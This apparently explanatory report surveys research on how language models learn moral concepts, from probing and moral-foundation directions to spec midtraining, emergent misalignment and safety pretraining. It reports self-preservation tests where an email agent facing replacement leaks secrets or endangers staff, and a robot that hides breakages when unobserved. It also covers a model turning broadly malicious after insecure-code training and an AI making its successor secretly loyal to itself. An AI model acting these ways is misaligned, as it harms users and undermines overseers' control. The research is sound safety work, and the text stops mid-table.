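ETHICS excludes cases that people disagree about, so a model can't use disagreement to work out which rules are local, as children may do. This also removes the hard cases in which a majority might be wrong. A high score on the remaining cases is good evidence that a model has learned the settled parts of one culture's morality, but weak evidence about anything else.

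### Looking inside a base model

Delphi did not show whether its moral knowledge came from the labels or from pretraining. Researchers can investigate this by examining a base model that hasn't yet been trained to answer moral questions.

The usual tool is a linear probe. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers, or stages of calculation, produces a long list of numbers. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers that each produce 2,048 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Researchers average these over the sentence and feed the averages, h, to the probe, a separate and very simple classifier:

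score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

A positive score from the probe means one verdict and a negative score the other. Training uses labelled sentences to set the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the model's numbers must already have contained the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. Researchers also supply the labels, so the probe can pick out a distinction that has no special role in the model. Probing is therefore better evidence that a model carries moral information than that it has a moral concept.

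### Moral words first

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used probes to track moral information as it appeared during pretraining. The Allen Institute had saved 37 copies of OLMo-2 1B, one before training and one after every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. By step 36,000, the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

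The first test used pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". By step 1,000, a probe could tell them apart with 76% accuracy, averaged over the layers. But a program that only counts words, with no information about their meaning, scores 86% on the same sentences. The probe's result at this stage therefore shows only that the model treated words like "betrayed" differently from words like "greeted", not that it had learned a moral distinction.

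A harder test kept the action the same and changed a milder word. For example, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother in one version and to humiliate him in the other, or a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. In the "role-reversal" sentences, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. The probe's average accuracy on these sentences passed 70% at about step 5,000, though this ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on which sentences the researcher held back. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson tested pleasant against unpleasant adjectives, and correct against scrambled grammar.

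| What the probe had to tell apart | Accuracy from counting words | First step at 70% or more | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Pleasant and unpleasant adjectives | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Correct and scrambled grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The order in which the abilities appear matches how well word-counting does on each test, so the order alone is weak evidence of moral learning. Reblitz-Richardson points this out and relies on a different result. The contextual sentences come in four types that share almost none of their key words, so a probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth can't succeed by memorising words. In the finished model, trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, such probes were right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for word-counting. Probes trained on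 role-reversal sentences were also right 85% of the time on new ones, compared with 57% for word-counting.

Both 85% figures come from the finished model, but most of the ability appeared early in training. In the untrained network, probes tested on an unfamiliar type of sentence scored close to chance. They reached 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, then hardly improved. Step 5,000 comes after roughly 10 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the finished model's training data.

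The probe may be detecting unpleasantness rather than wrongness. A language model learns that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant, whereas word-counting treats them as unrelated, and this alone could help a probe transfer from one type of sentence to another. The loaf of bread example is evidence against this explanation, because the better deed goes with the sadder word, "hungry". Probes scored at least 80% on whichever of the four types they had not seen. But giving bread to a rich man is hardly wrong, so even here the probe may be picking up something looser than right and wrong, like kindness.

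### Several kinds of wrong with something in common

Other researchers have looked for finer distinctions. Moral foundations theory, a popular account in psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for all five in seven base models from Western and Chinese developers, each with between 7 and 70 billion adjustable numbers.

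For each moral foundation, such as loyalty, researchers averaged a model's internal numbers over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The result is a direction in the space of those numbers. If the loyalty direction captures something real about loyalty, Reddit posts that people have labelled as being about loyalty should lie further along it than a baseline of breaches of mere convention. This was true for every foundation in every base model, 35 cases in all.

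Some of the successes were slight. Yu and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups of posts in units of their typical spread, and it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. At the lower end, the groups overlap almost entirely. The researchers also used whichever layer gave the biggest gap, which inflates the results. Still, 35 successes out of 35 are unlikely to be due to luck, and the gaps were present before the models were trained as assistants. That training widened the gap for care in one of Meta's Llama models and narrowed all five gaps in one of the Chinese Qwen models.

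Yu and colleagues also addressed the main weakness of probing by changing the models' internal numbers. When they pushed a model along the direction for one foundation, its answers to a moral questionnaire gave that foundation more weight, and when they pushed the opposite way, the answers gave it less. The effect grew steadily in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, across both base and assistant models. So these directions influence what the models say about morality, though they may also represent other things.

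Even if the foundations have separate directions, those directions may have something in common. The method of Yu and colleagues is badly suited to detecting this, because subtracting the other foundations also removes whatever they share. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, instead compared sentences about each foundation with matching neutral sentences, and added liberty as a sixth foundation. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In OLMo-2 1B, the cosines between the six moral directions averaged 0.26. Those between six non-moral directions found in the same way, for features such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013.

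The model therefore represents betrayal and cheating as different things that have something in common. This bears on the dispute about whether wrong acts share a pattern, though the pattern here is in how people describe such acts. The common part could also be emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal are upsetting as well as moral. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control that would settle this but did not run it. The control would use emotional but non-moral sentences, paired with neutral ones.

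When Reblitz-Richardson had software group a larger model's internal numbers for moral sentences without any labels, the groups hardly matched the six foundations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the best score was 0.03. The moral distinctions were easy to find with labelled examples, but they were not the most prominent differences between the sentences, so a learner without labels may not find them.

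### Text without verdicts

OLMo-2 1B started from a clean slate. Probes of the untrained network performed at about chance, and nobody gave it a list of duties or a set of labels. By the end of pretraining, a simple probe could detect moral information in the network. This is the best evidence so far that a learner can begin with no ethical concepts and still acquire moral distinctions.

But pretraining text is full of moral verdicts, and a sentence like "what a horrible thing to do to your sister" works much like a label. So these studies can't show whether a learner that knew a lot about people, but had never seen a moral verdict, could learn to tell right from wrong using examples its teachers chose.

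One part of Reblitz-Richardson's first study comes close to varying the amount of moral language. The researcher took OLMo-2 1B at training step 1,000 and trained one copy further on fables and fairy tales, a second on bare statements like "Stealing is wrong", and a third on Darwin. Probes for moral words scored 74% or 75% in all three, so training on moral texts gave no advantage over training on Darwin. The copy trained on bare statements was somewhat easier to disrupt by adding random noise to its internal numbers. But all three had already been trained on about two billion tokens of ordinary text, and the extra training was tiny by comparison.

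A proper test would need at least four models of the same design, each trained from scratch:

1. The first reads ordinary text.
2. The second reads the same text with the moral verdicts removed.
3. The third reads ordinary text with an equal number of other passages about people removed. Any filter for moral language will also throw out a lot of information about quarrels, injuries and families, and the second model might do badly only because it missed that.
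4. The fourth reads text that keeps every moral word but shuffles which acts the words describe, so that "disgraceful" is as likely to refer to a rescue as to a robbery.

All four would then learn from the same labelled examples, first a hundred, then a thousand, then ten thousand. The researchers would test them on kinds of conduct that the labels never covered, described in plain words that all four had read. If the second model learned nearly as well as the third, the teachers' examples would have been enough for a model with ordinary knowledge of people. If the second did much worse than the third but the fourth did well, the second probably lacked only the vocabulary. If the fourth did badly too, the second lacked experience of which acts people condemn.

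Two more controls would be easy to add. Researchers could also train each model on an arbitrary rule of the same form as a moral one, such as "wrong if it happened outdoors and not on a Sunday". A model with no ethical bias should learn the two rules about equally easily, provided the facts each depends on are equally easy to read from the text. The test sentences should also include sad events that are nobody's fault and cheerful descriptions of fraud, so that a model can't pass by detecting unpleasantness.

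The filter would be the hardest part. Deleting "wrong" and "should not have" is easy, but words like "murdered" and "betrayed" both describe and condemn an act. The researchers could replace "murdered" with "killed on purpose", and a stricter filter would also remove apologies, punishments and outrage. They would need to train a model at each level of strictness, because every step also removes some of the information a learner needs about what hurts people. To check whether moral judgments remained, they could show one group of readers a filtered passage and another a bare list of the same events, then ask both what the author thought of the people involved. If the first group guessed better, the filtered passage would still convey the author's judgment.

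The models could be fairly small. OLMo-2 1B has about 1.5 billion parameters, and moral meaning in context was readable in it after about 10 billion tokens of training, so the first version of the experiment would need far less computing power than a commercial chatbot does.

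## Can the right examples teach the wrong concept?

A learner can agree with its teachers on every training example and every test case and still have learned a different concept from the one they meant. Suppose a household robot's teachers watch it all day and label what it does. When it breaks a cup and tells them, they label this "good". When it breaks a cup and hides the pieces, they always find them and label this "bad". All the labels are correct. They fit the concept "be honest about breakages", but they fit "do what my teachers will approve of" equally well, because the teachers see everything during these lessons. If the robot later breaks a cup in an empty house and can hide the pieces without being found out, only the first concept requires it to tell anyone.

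Unlike "grue", "do what my teachers will approve of" is a simple and natural concept, so a preference for simplicity might even favour it.

### Smiles and pictures of smiles

The best-known dispute about this problem began with a proposal to make machines love us. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that laws for robots are bound to be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Hibbard wanted to shape machines' motivations instead. Engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser permanently into a much more capable machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they weren't. The danger Hibbard saw was that a machine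 maximising average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so its model should be a mother who values each of her children.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* describes a different danger. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled "no". Years later, it is powerful enough to build things out of individual molecules, and it has to classify another human smile, a galaxy and a microscopic model of a smiling face. A rule that accepts only the human smile fits every label the machine received, but so does a rule that also accepts the model. If the machine learned the second rule, it could earn far more reward by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces than by making anyone happy. In an earlier version of the argument, which Hibbard quoted in a 2003 email, the tiny objects were mannequins.

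Yudkowsky also tells a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned from 100 photographs and then classified another 100 perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source, and the story may not be true. But it shows how a test on held-back examples can fail when they share a flaw with the training examples.

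Hibbard objected in June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine could also build a recogniser that was better than any human and would not be fooled by tiny pictures of smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from one of a forest because the pixels differ, but the pixels don't determine which photographs belong together. If the army had wanted a cloud detector, a network that learned to find tanks would have seemed just as mistaken. Yudkowsky also pointed out that while the machine is too weak to make molecular smiles, nobody gets the chance to label one "no". By the time it can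 make them, it can make so many that they far outweigh its makers' frowns.

Hibbard's better reply was that people depend on classifying things in roughly the same way as one another, and that an intelligent machine would learn to do so too if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. Hibbard had already revised the plan in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning from people instead of being fixed in advance. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise again, because the machine would also have to learn what counts as agreement, and might include tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" in that category.

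Hibbard was right that a machine that learns enough about people will learn how they classify things. Today's chatbots can easily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. But such a machine has also learned many other ways to classify smiles, and its reward could depend on one of those even if it knows which one people use. Yudkowsky's argument still holds here, and it was especially strong against the original plan, in which a simple machine would learn the concept and engineers would then freeze it.

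Yudkowsky added that the plan would fail even with a perfect concept of a smile, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded a similar problem, that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but considered it moot because he now saw a real error in the plan.

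### Cases that leave no trace in the labels

Yudkowsky thought moral concepts were worse than smiles in this respect. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought over whether to end her life support. A machine that had learned to separate pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece could not use those pictures to work out whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her position, so the considerations that matter in her case did not affect the labels. He concluded that learning from labelled examples can't be enough.

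That seems too strong. People hadn't settled the question in advance either. They approached it with considerations learned from ordinary cases, such as what a patient is aware of and what she would have wanted. A learner could do the same if its examples covered those considerations. If it had instead learned a shortcut such as "breathing people are alive", which would have given the right answer for every Greek, it would fail.

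### Too strict, too loose or unpredictable

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that every way of giving a machine its moral concepts goes wrong. Programmers can define the key words strictly, but if "respect people" means "never start using force against anyone", the machine can't drag someone off an unsafe bridge. They can leave the machine some freedom to interpret the words, but in the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm decides that it has to enslave them for their own protection. Or the machine can learn the meanings from human behaviour, in which case Arvan expects it to be unpredictable and to copy our failings, perhaps in exaggerated form.

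Arvan directs the complaint about strictness mainly at programmed meanings, but it also applies to rules that machines learn. Arvan also criticizes GenEth, a later program by the Andersons that learned a rule for driving from a few simple cases. Its answers to 24 questions matched those of five ethicists 88% of the time. By its driving rule, one action is preferable to another if it scores at least one point better on staying in lane, *or* on preventing a collision, or on several other conditions. Suppose a driver can avoid a crash only by swerving out of the lane. Staying in the lane scores better on the first condition and swerving scores better on the second, so by the rule as Arvan prints it, each action is preferable to the other. Such a rule can fit its training cases only if none of them contains this kind of conflict.

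Arvan proposes giving machines the ability and motive to imagine possible pasts and futures from other people's points of view. They would then aim for interpretations that the moral community could accept, and revise them as people renegotiated what is acceptable. This might help with cases nobody foresaw, but the machine would still have to learn what acceptance is, and it could make the same mistake as a robot that learned to avoid getting caught.

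The objection that we can't predict which concept a model will learn is easier to test, because researchers can now give two models identical examples and try to control which concept each one learns.

### Cream cheese and America

The clearest experiment of this kind is in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). A model spec is a document describing how developers want a model to behave. The researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small base model from Meta, and trained each on artificial documents discussing its own spec. They did this in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable, accessible things and the other to a liking for American culture.

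Both models then received the same fine-tuning on conversations expressing those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Cream cheese is both cheaper and more American than Brie, so these examples couldn't show which value the researchers had in mind.

The two models generalised differently. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas the fine-tuning never covered, including art, transport and fashion. The other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random starting points. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both.

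A simple calculation shows why both kinds of training might matter. Suppose that, after the documents, a learner gives a probability of 9% to "prefers affordable things", 1% to "prefers American things" and 90% to "has a separate taste for each cheese, with no general value behind it". It then sees ten preferences, all for the cheaper and more American cheese. The first two hypotheses predicted all ten. The third gave each of them a chance of 1/2, so it gave the whole series a chance of 1/1,024. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these chances and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives:

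| | Before the examples | After the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers affordable things | 9% | 89% |
| Prefers American things | 1% | 10% |
| Separate taste for each cheese | 90% | 1% |

The examples make it very likely that there is some general value, but affordability is still nine times as probable as America. That difference comes entirely from the background beliefs. Neural networks don't literally do this calculation, but the experiment came out as it would suggest.

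Likewise, the robot in the cups example would be more likely to learn honesty from the same labels if it already believed that its teachers value honesty because people need to know what has happened in their homes.

### From conversations to conduct

Li and colleagues then tested the method on more serious behaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why "the end justifies the means" is unreliable reasoning. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that didn't involve email accounts or any temptation to cause harm.

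Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone was also much less effective than the combination. Without the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many fine-tuning examples to reach similar performance using conversations without written reasoning.

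This is impressive, though the documents dealt directly with self-preservation, the subject of the test. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents. The method therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce. Li and colleagues found that adding the reasons behind each rule to a spec improved the results further.

Two other laboratories have had broadly similar results. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits it was supposed to have, then on conversations that displayed them. The conversations were effective at making the traits carry over to new settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares models midtrained towards good conduct, towards bad conduct and towards neither. The models ranked in the expected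 order on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, but the differences were smaller than the gap of about 15 percentage points in an earlier study.

### Bad code and bad character

Examples can also teach a much broader concept than anyone intended. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on computer code with security flaws. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and even to remarks like "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it with examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

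The flawed code fits the narrow concept "write insecure programs", but it also fits "be a character who would harm the person asking for help". According to one popular account, the persona selection model, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly selects and refines one of them. If so, a few thousand lines of flawed code could be enough to select a malicious character.

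Forgetting may also be part of the explanation, since any further training can overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused some misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to play a villain, so the misalignment they caused probably came from forgetting. The additional misalignment from the downvoted answers must come from their content.

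### Five hundred refusals

If bad examples in one area can worsen a model's conduct in others, good examples might improve it. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this on Mistral 7B, a small model they had trained only to be helpful. After this training, more than 90% of its responses to a set of dangerous requests were unsafe.

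The researchers built the training examples from requests such as one asking whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. The helpful model gave tips, and a larger model then criticised and rewrote the answer according to one of four short constitutions. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, here a Kantian ethics of duties; and virtue ethics. The fourth described a subordinate assistant that accepts human authority. Each new model trained on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten ones. For some models the rewritten answers covered every kind of dangerous request, and for others only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers removed examples that also belonged to certain other categories, so that the harassment examples, for instance, didn't also teach the model about weapons.

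Every narrowly trained model became much safer in general, including on kinds of request that the researchers had filtered out of its training. Even the least safe of them, a subordinate model trained on harassment, gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The broadly trained models were safer still. The constitution that produced the safest model also changed, from the consequentialist one when the examples covered only harassment to the virtue one when training was broad.

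These safety scores can't show that the models learned anything about ethics. The rule "refuse whatever sounds dangerous" fits all 500 refusals, and a model that learned only that rule would also score very well on a test made up of dangerous requests.

Del Pinal and colleagues therefore used a second test, asking each model whether it would make each of 360 statements, such as "I aim to live my life striving to develop my virtues". The consequentialist models' answers became more utilitarian and less supportive of strict moral rules, while the deontological models' answers moved the other way. This happened even when all the safety examples came from one category. The result was less informative for virtue ethics, because the original model's answers already favored it. The subordinate outlook carried over only weakly, partly because the broadly trained model's answers were so hedged.

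A habit of refusing wouldn't produce these differences, so the examples conveyed something about the outlook behind them, though it is less clear how much. An answer rewritten on Kantian principles may well mention duties, so a model could learn to talk like a Kantian without deciding like one. A stronger test would give the models choices in which the theories recommend different acts, and record what the models choose.

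### How far the lesson spreads

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a few examples change a model's whole character, although both kinds of spreading can look that way. The researchers took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and measured how far the model's internal numbers for each question were from its average for a set of harmful training examples. They then fine-tuned models on the harmful examples and asked them the questions. Another model scored how evil the answers were.

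The further a question was from the training examples, the less evil the answer tended to be. The average correlation across 12 combinations of model and training data was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. The same models showed almost no such pattern before the harmful training. The researchers reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest result, which somewhat exaggerates the correlation, and the scoring model agreed only moderately well with human raters. But the pattern appeared in every combination and across many layers.

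They also compared the models trained on insecure code with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave evil answers to both near and far questions, with an average correlation of −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 for the models trained on insecure code. So the training had not switched the latter to a generally evil character. This doesn't refute every version of the persona account, since a model might take on a character more fully in some settings than in others.

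When the researchers presented the same harmful content as code instead of advice, the models were on average about half as misaligned. Bad medical advice is just as wrong in a line of code as in a sentence, so a model that had simply learned "harm people" should have been equally affected by both. These models learned something that was partly about harm and partly about the kind of request. Adding a few random characters to the end of a question could also change how evil the answer was.

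The same may well be true of good examples, which would explain why Del Pinal and colleagues' narrowly trained models were less safe than the broadly trained ones. If so, teachers can't count on a few lessons to cover every situation, because the lessons will have the least effect on situations least like them, which are also the ones teachers are least likely to have thought of.

### Would a clean-slate learner generalise this broadly?

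None of these models started from a clean slate, because they had all finished pretraining before the experiments began. Both explanations of the spreading also depend on what a model learned earlier. It can't take on a malicious character unless it has learned what such characters are like. And if the effect fades with distance, that distance depends on how the model already represents different questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal numbers from before the harmful fine-tuning could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well it behaved on different questions afterwards, even when they took the numbers from the base model.

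Not all of this earlier learning has to be about ethics. A learner that knew what hurts people but had never read a moral verdict could learn the rule "wrong if it hurts someone" from labelled examples of harassment, and that rule would also cover helping to make a bomb. The cheese experiment required the models to know about prices and countries, but not about right and wrong. Teachers could therefore use explanations to guide a clean-slate learner towards the concept they meant, as long as it already understood the terms they used.

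Other kinds of spreading probably need ethical concepts. For training on insecure code to lead a learner to answer a bored person cruelly, the learner has to connect both with something like malice. Five hundred refusals are far too few to teach all of consequentialism to a learner that has never encountered it, though they may be enough to activate the concept in one that has.

The models proposed earlier, trained on text with and without moral verdicts, would be a good way to test this. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of each model on refusals of harassment and a fresh copy on insecure code, then measure how far the good or bad conduct spreads to other situations. If good conduct spread less in the model trained without verdicts, researchers would have to train it on more kinds of wrongdoing separately. But that model might also be harder to corrupt, because it would have no concept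 of a villain for the insecure code to activate.

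## What would supervised early training have to contain?

The models in the cheese and refusal experiments had all finished pretraining, so teaching a clean-slate learner has to begin earlier. Its teachers must decide which examples to use, when in training to introduce them, and who should write them. Several research groups have recently trained language models from scratch to compare the options. They also trained them on ordinary text, so none of these experiments is a pure test of a clean-slate learner, but the results are a good guide to what the lessons should contain.

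### Raising a model instead of training it

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose the most ambitious plan in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They want developers to rewrite the pretraining text so that a model learns values together with knowledge, "from training token 1 onward". They argue that developers leave values until last only because early models were too weak for anyone to worry about them, and that the resulting values are so superficial that a clever prompt or a little further training can remove them.

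In the rewritten text, a single "I" would experience everything. The model would read *Moby Dick* through an account by someone who is reading it today. An encyclopaedia article on forestry might become a conversation in which a kind grandfather explains how to look after a wood and why it matters. The "I" would take part in such conversations as a student, a friend or a relative. The lessons would start with simple definitions of honesty, move on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas from medicine and law.

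Aydin and colleagues hope that connecting every fact to the same "I", and the "I" to its values, will make it hard for the model to use its knowledge against those values. This is a guess about how networks store what they learn, and the proposal included no experiment.

People couldn't rewrite that much text, so existing models would have to do it. Aydin and colleagues accept that people can trick these models into misbehaving (jailbreaking), but they don't think this matters here, because nobody would be trying to trick a model that was writing lessons in a closed environment. They also concede that somebody has to choose the values, although the text could convey them without anyone writing a moral code.

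A raised model would start from a clean slate, but its teacher would be a model that had learned ethics from human writing and from a company's fine-tuning. The raised model would therefore learn the teacher's ethical mistakes too.

### Checking the lessons with written rules

Values that a model picks up from stories are hard to inspect. Drechsler and Plump therefore propose "formal raising", which adds a list of explicit rules to the training. Each rule has a priority and a test for whether an action violates it. To compare two actions, a program finds the highest priority at which they violate different numbers of rules, and prefers the action with fewer violations there. Some rules can be strict, and the program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if an alternative breaks none.

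Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The program selects the lie without a rule that permits lying to save a life, and it still records the lie as a violation. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that it can't decide. The teachers can then write a new lesson about that case or add a rule. Drechsler and Plump also suggest using the program's verdicts as labels for training examples.

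Drechsler and Plump say that any proof holds only for the chosen rules and the program's description of the situation. That description contains statements like "this action manipulates a person", and much of an ethical learner's task is to work out whether such statements are true. The Andersons' medical program had the same weakness. The fixed order of priorities can also give strange results. Serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has 40, so the program would publish a whole city's medical records to spare one person a serious injury. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a strict order may be too rigid. So far they have run the program only on small scenarios they made up, and they have only outlined how it would be used to train a model.

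### When should the lessons begin?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They made their safety material from harmful web pages. They used a language model to rewrite some pages, keeping the useful facts and explaining why the conduct was dangerous. The worst pages became conversations in which someone asks for help with something harmful and gets a refusal with a reason. In one set of experiments, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages.

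One model received this material from the start, a second after 20% of its training, and a third after 60%. The second and third models read only text rated as safe until then. A fourth model read only safe text throughout.

The researchers first tested the models with ordinary decoding, which picks each next token at random from the few most likely ones. The models that started the safety material at 20% or 60% were the least likely to continue a harmful passage, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely. The pattern was similar after all four received the same assistant fine-tuning. The researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics to see how well their safe behavior lasted, and it lasted best in the model that started the safety material at 20%.

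In most tests, though, steering worked best for the model that had seen the warning tags from the beginning. Steering uses the tags to guide a model while it writes, by keeping ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discarding the half most likely to lead to a tag. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that started earlier. But when attackers added a string of characters optimised to break each model, the 20% and 60% starts did best, even with steering.

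Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs some general knowledge before safety lessons can teach it more than shallow cues, whereas its ability to tell when a tag is due improves with practice alone. They didn't test either explanation. Models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the differences between models may not come from timing alone. But quantity can't be the only factor, because the earliest start wasn't the safest under ordinary decoding.

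Three of the people who proposed model raising have since helped to test it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For about 10% of the documents, another model wrote a short first-person comment that judged the content by a constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the comments wouldn't appear only alongside bad conduct. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text. The team trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage.

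The early comments affected the models' values much more than the late ones. The model that had comments from the start followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in dilemmas that its training had never targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice as its most important values, while the late model and the models without any comments ranked learning and creativity highest.

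On risky choices, the early start outperformed the late one by about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 points in the larger one. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, especially as the larger one was also trained on five times as much text. But the result is encouraging for model raising, which would be of little use if its benefits disappeared in larger models.

The late comments protected against jailbreaks at least as well as the early ones. This fits Sam and colleagues' finding that a delayed start often gives the most robust refusals. Developers may therefore want to start this training early to shape what a model values, and repeat it later so that the model reliably refuses harmful requests. The benefits of the early comments also depended on the fine-tuning, and shrank when Minder and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary assistant answers instead of answers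 in the same first-person voice.

### Why a learner may need to see bad conduct

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. A possible explanation is that if every act in a learner's examples is permissible, the rule "everything is permissible" fits all of them. The learner may then never find out that some acts are impermissible, let alone which ones.

Hiding bad conduct from a learner is also harder than it looks, because the learner can work it out from harmless facts. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an invented medical world where drugs have good and bad effects. A passage counted as harmless if it stated what a drug does, even if the drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but as harmful if it answered someone who asked which drug would cause heart failure. The researchers removed every harmful passage and trained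 a small model on the rest.

The training data still included which drugs cause heart failure, along with the reverse kind of question about good effects, so the model could combine them. After fine-tuning, it refused direct requests. But when attackers wrote the first word of its answer, it gave harmful answers 31% of the time, and 43% of the time after further harmless training. Removing every mention of a bad effect brought both figures close to zero, but only because the model had learned much less medicine, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%.

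The best results came from keeping the facts and inserting frequent verdicts of "Safe" or "Unsafe" into the text. The two attacks then succeeded 8% and 2% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 75%. This doesn't prove that the model had a better concept of harm, because its training also taught it to judge its own answers as it wrote them and to stop after the word "Unsafe". Describing harmful conduct as dangerous was not enough. When the researchers trained a model on harmful passages they had rewritten in this way, the attacks succeeded 43% and 62% of the time.

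*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a related result for offensive language. Adding toxic text to pretraining made a model more toxic if nobody corrected it. But with about 10% toxic text, the model was easier to correct afterwards than one trained only on clean text. A plausible reason is that a model can't learn to avoid a kind of language it can barely recognise. So there is a good case for showing a learner bad conduct, as long as the lessons clearly label it as bad and the learner practises using the labels.

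### Stories about well-behaved machines

Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about artificial intelligence, including science fiction in which machines deceive their makers. If a model learns from this text that AI systems lie and seek power, it may behave that way when someone asks it to act as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

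The test had 4,174 questions, each with one good option and one tempting bad one. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For about two-thirds of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, and added them to the training text, making up about 1% of it. They generated none for the remaining questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any fine-tuning.

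| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
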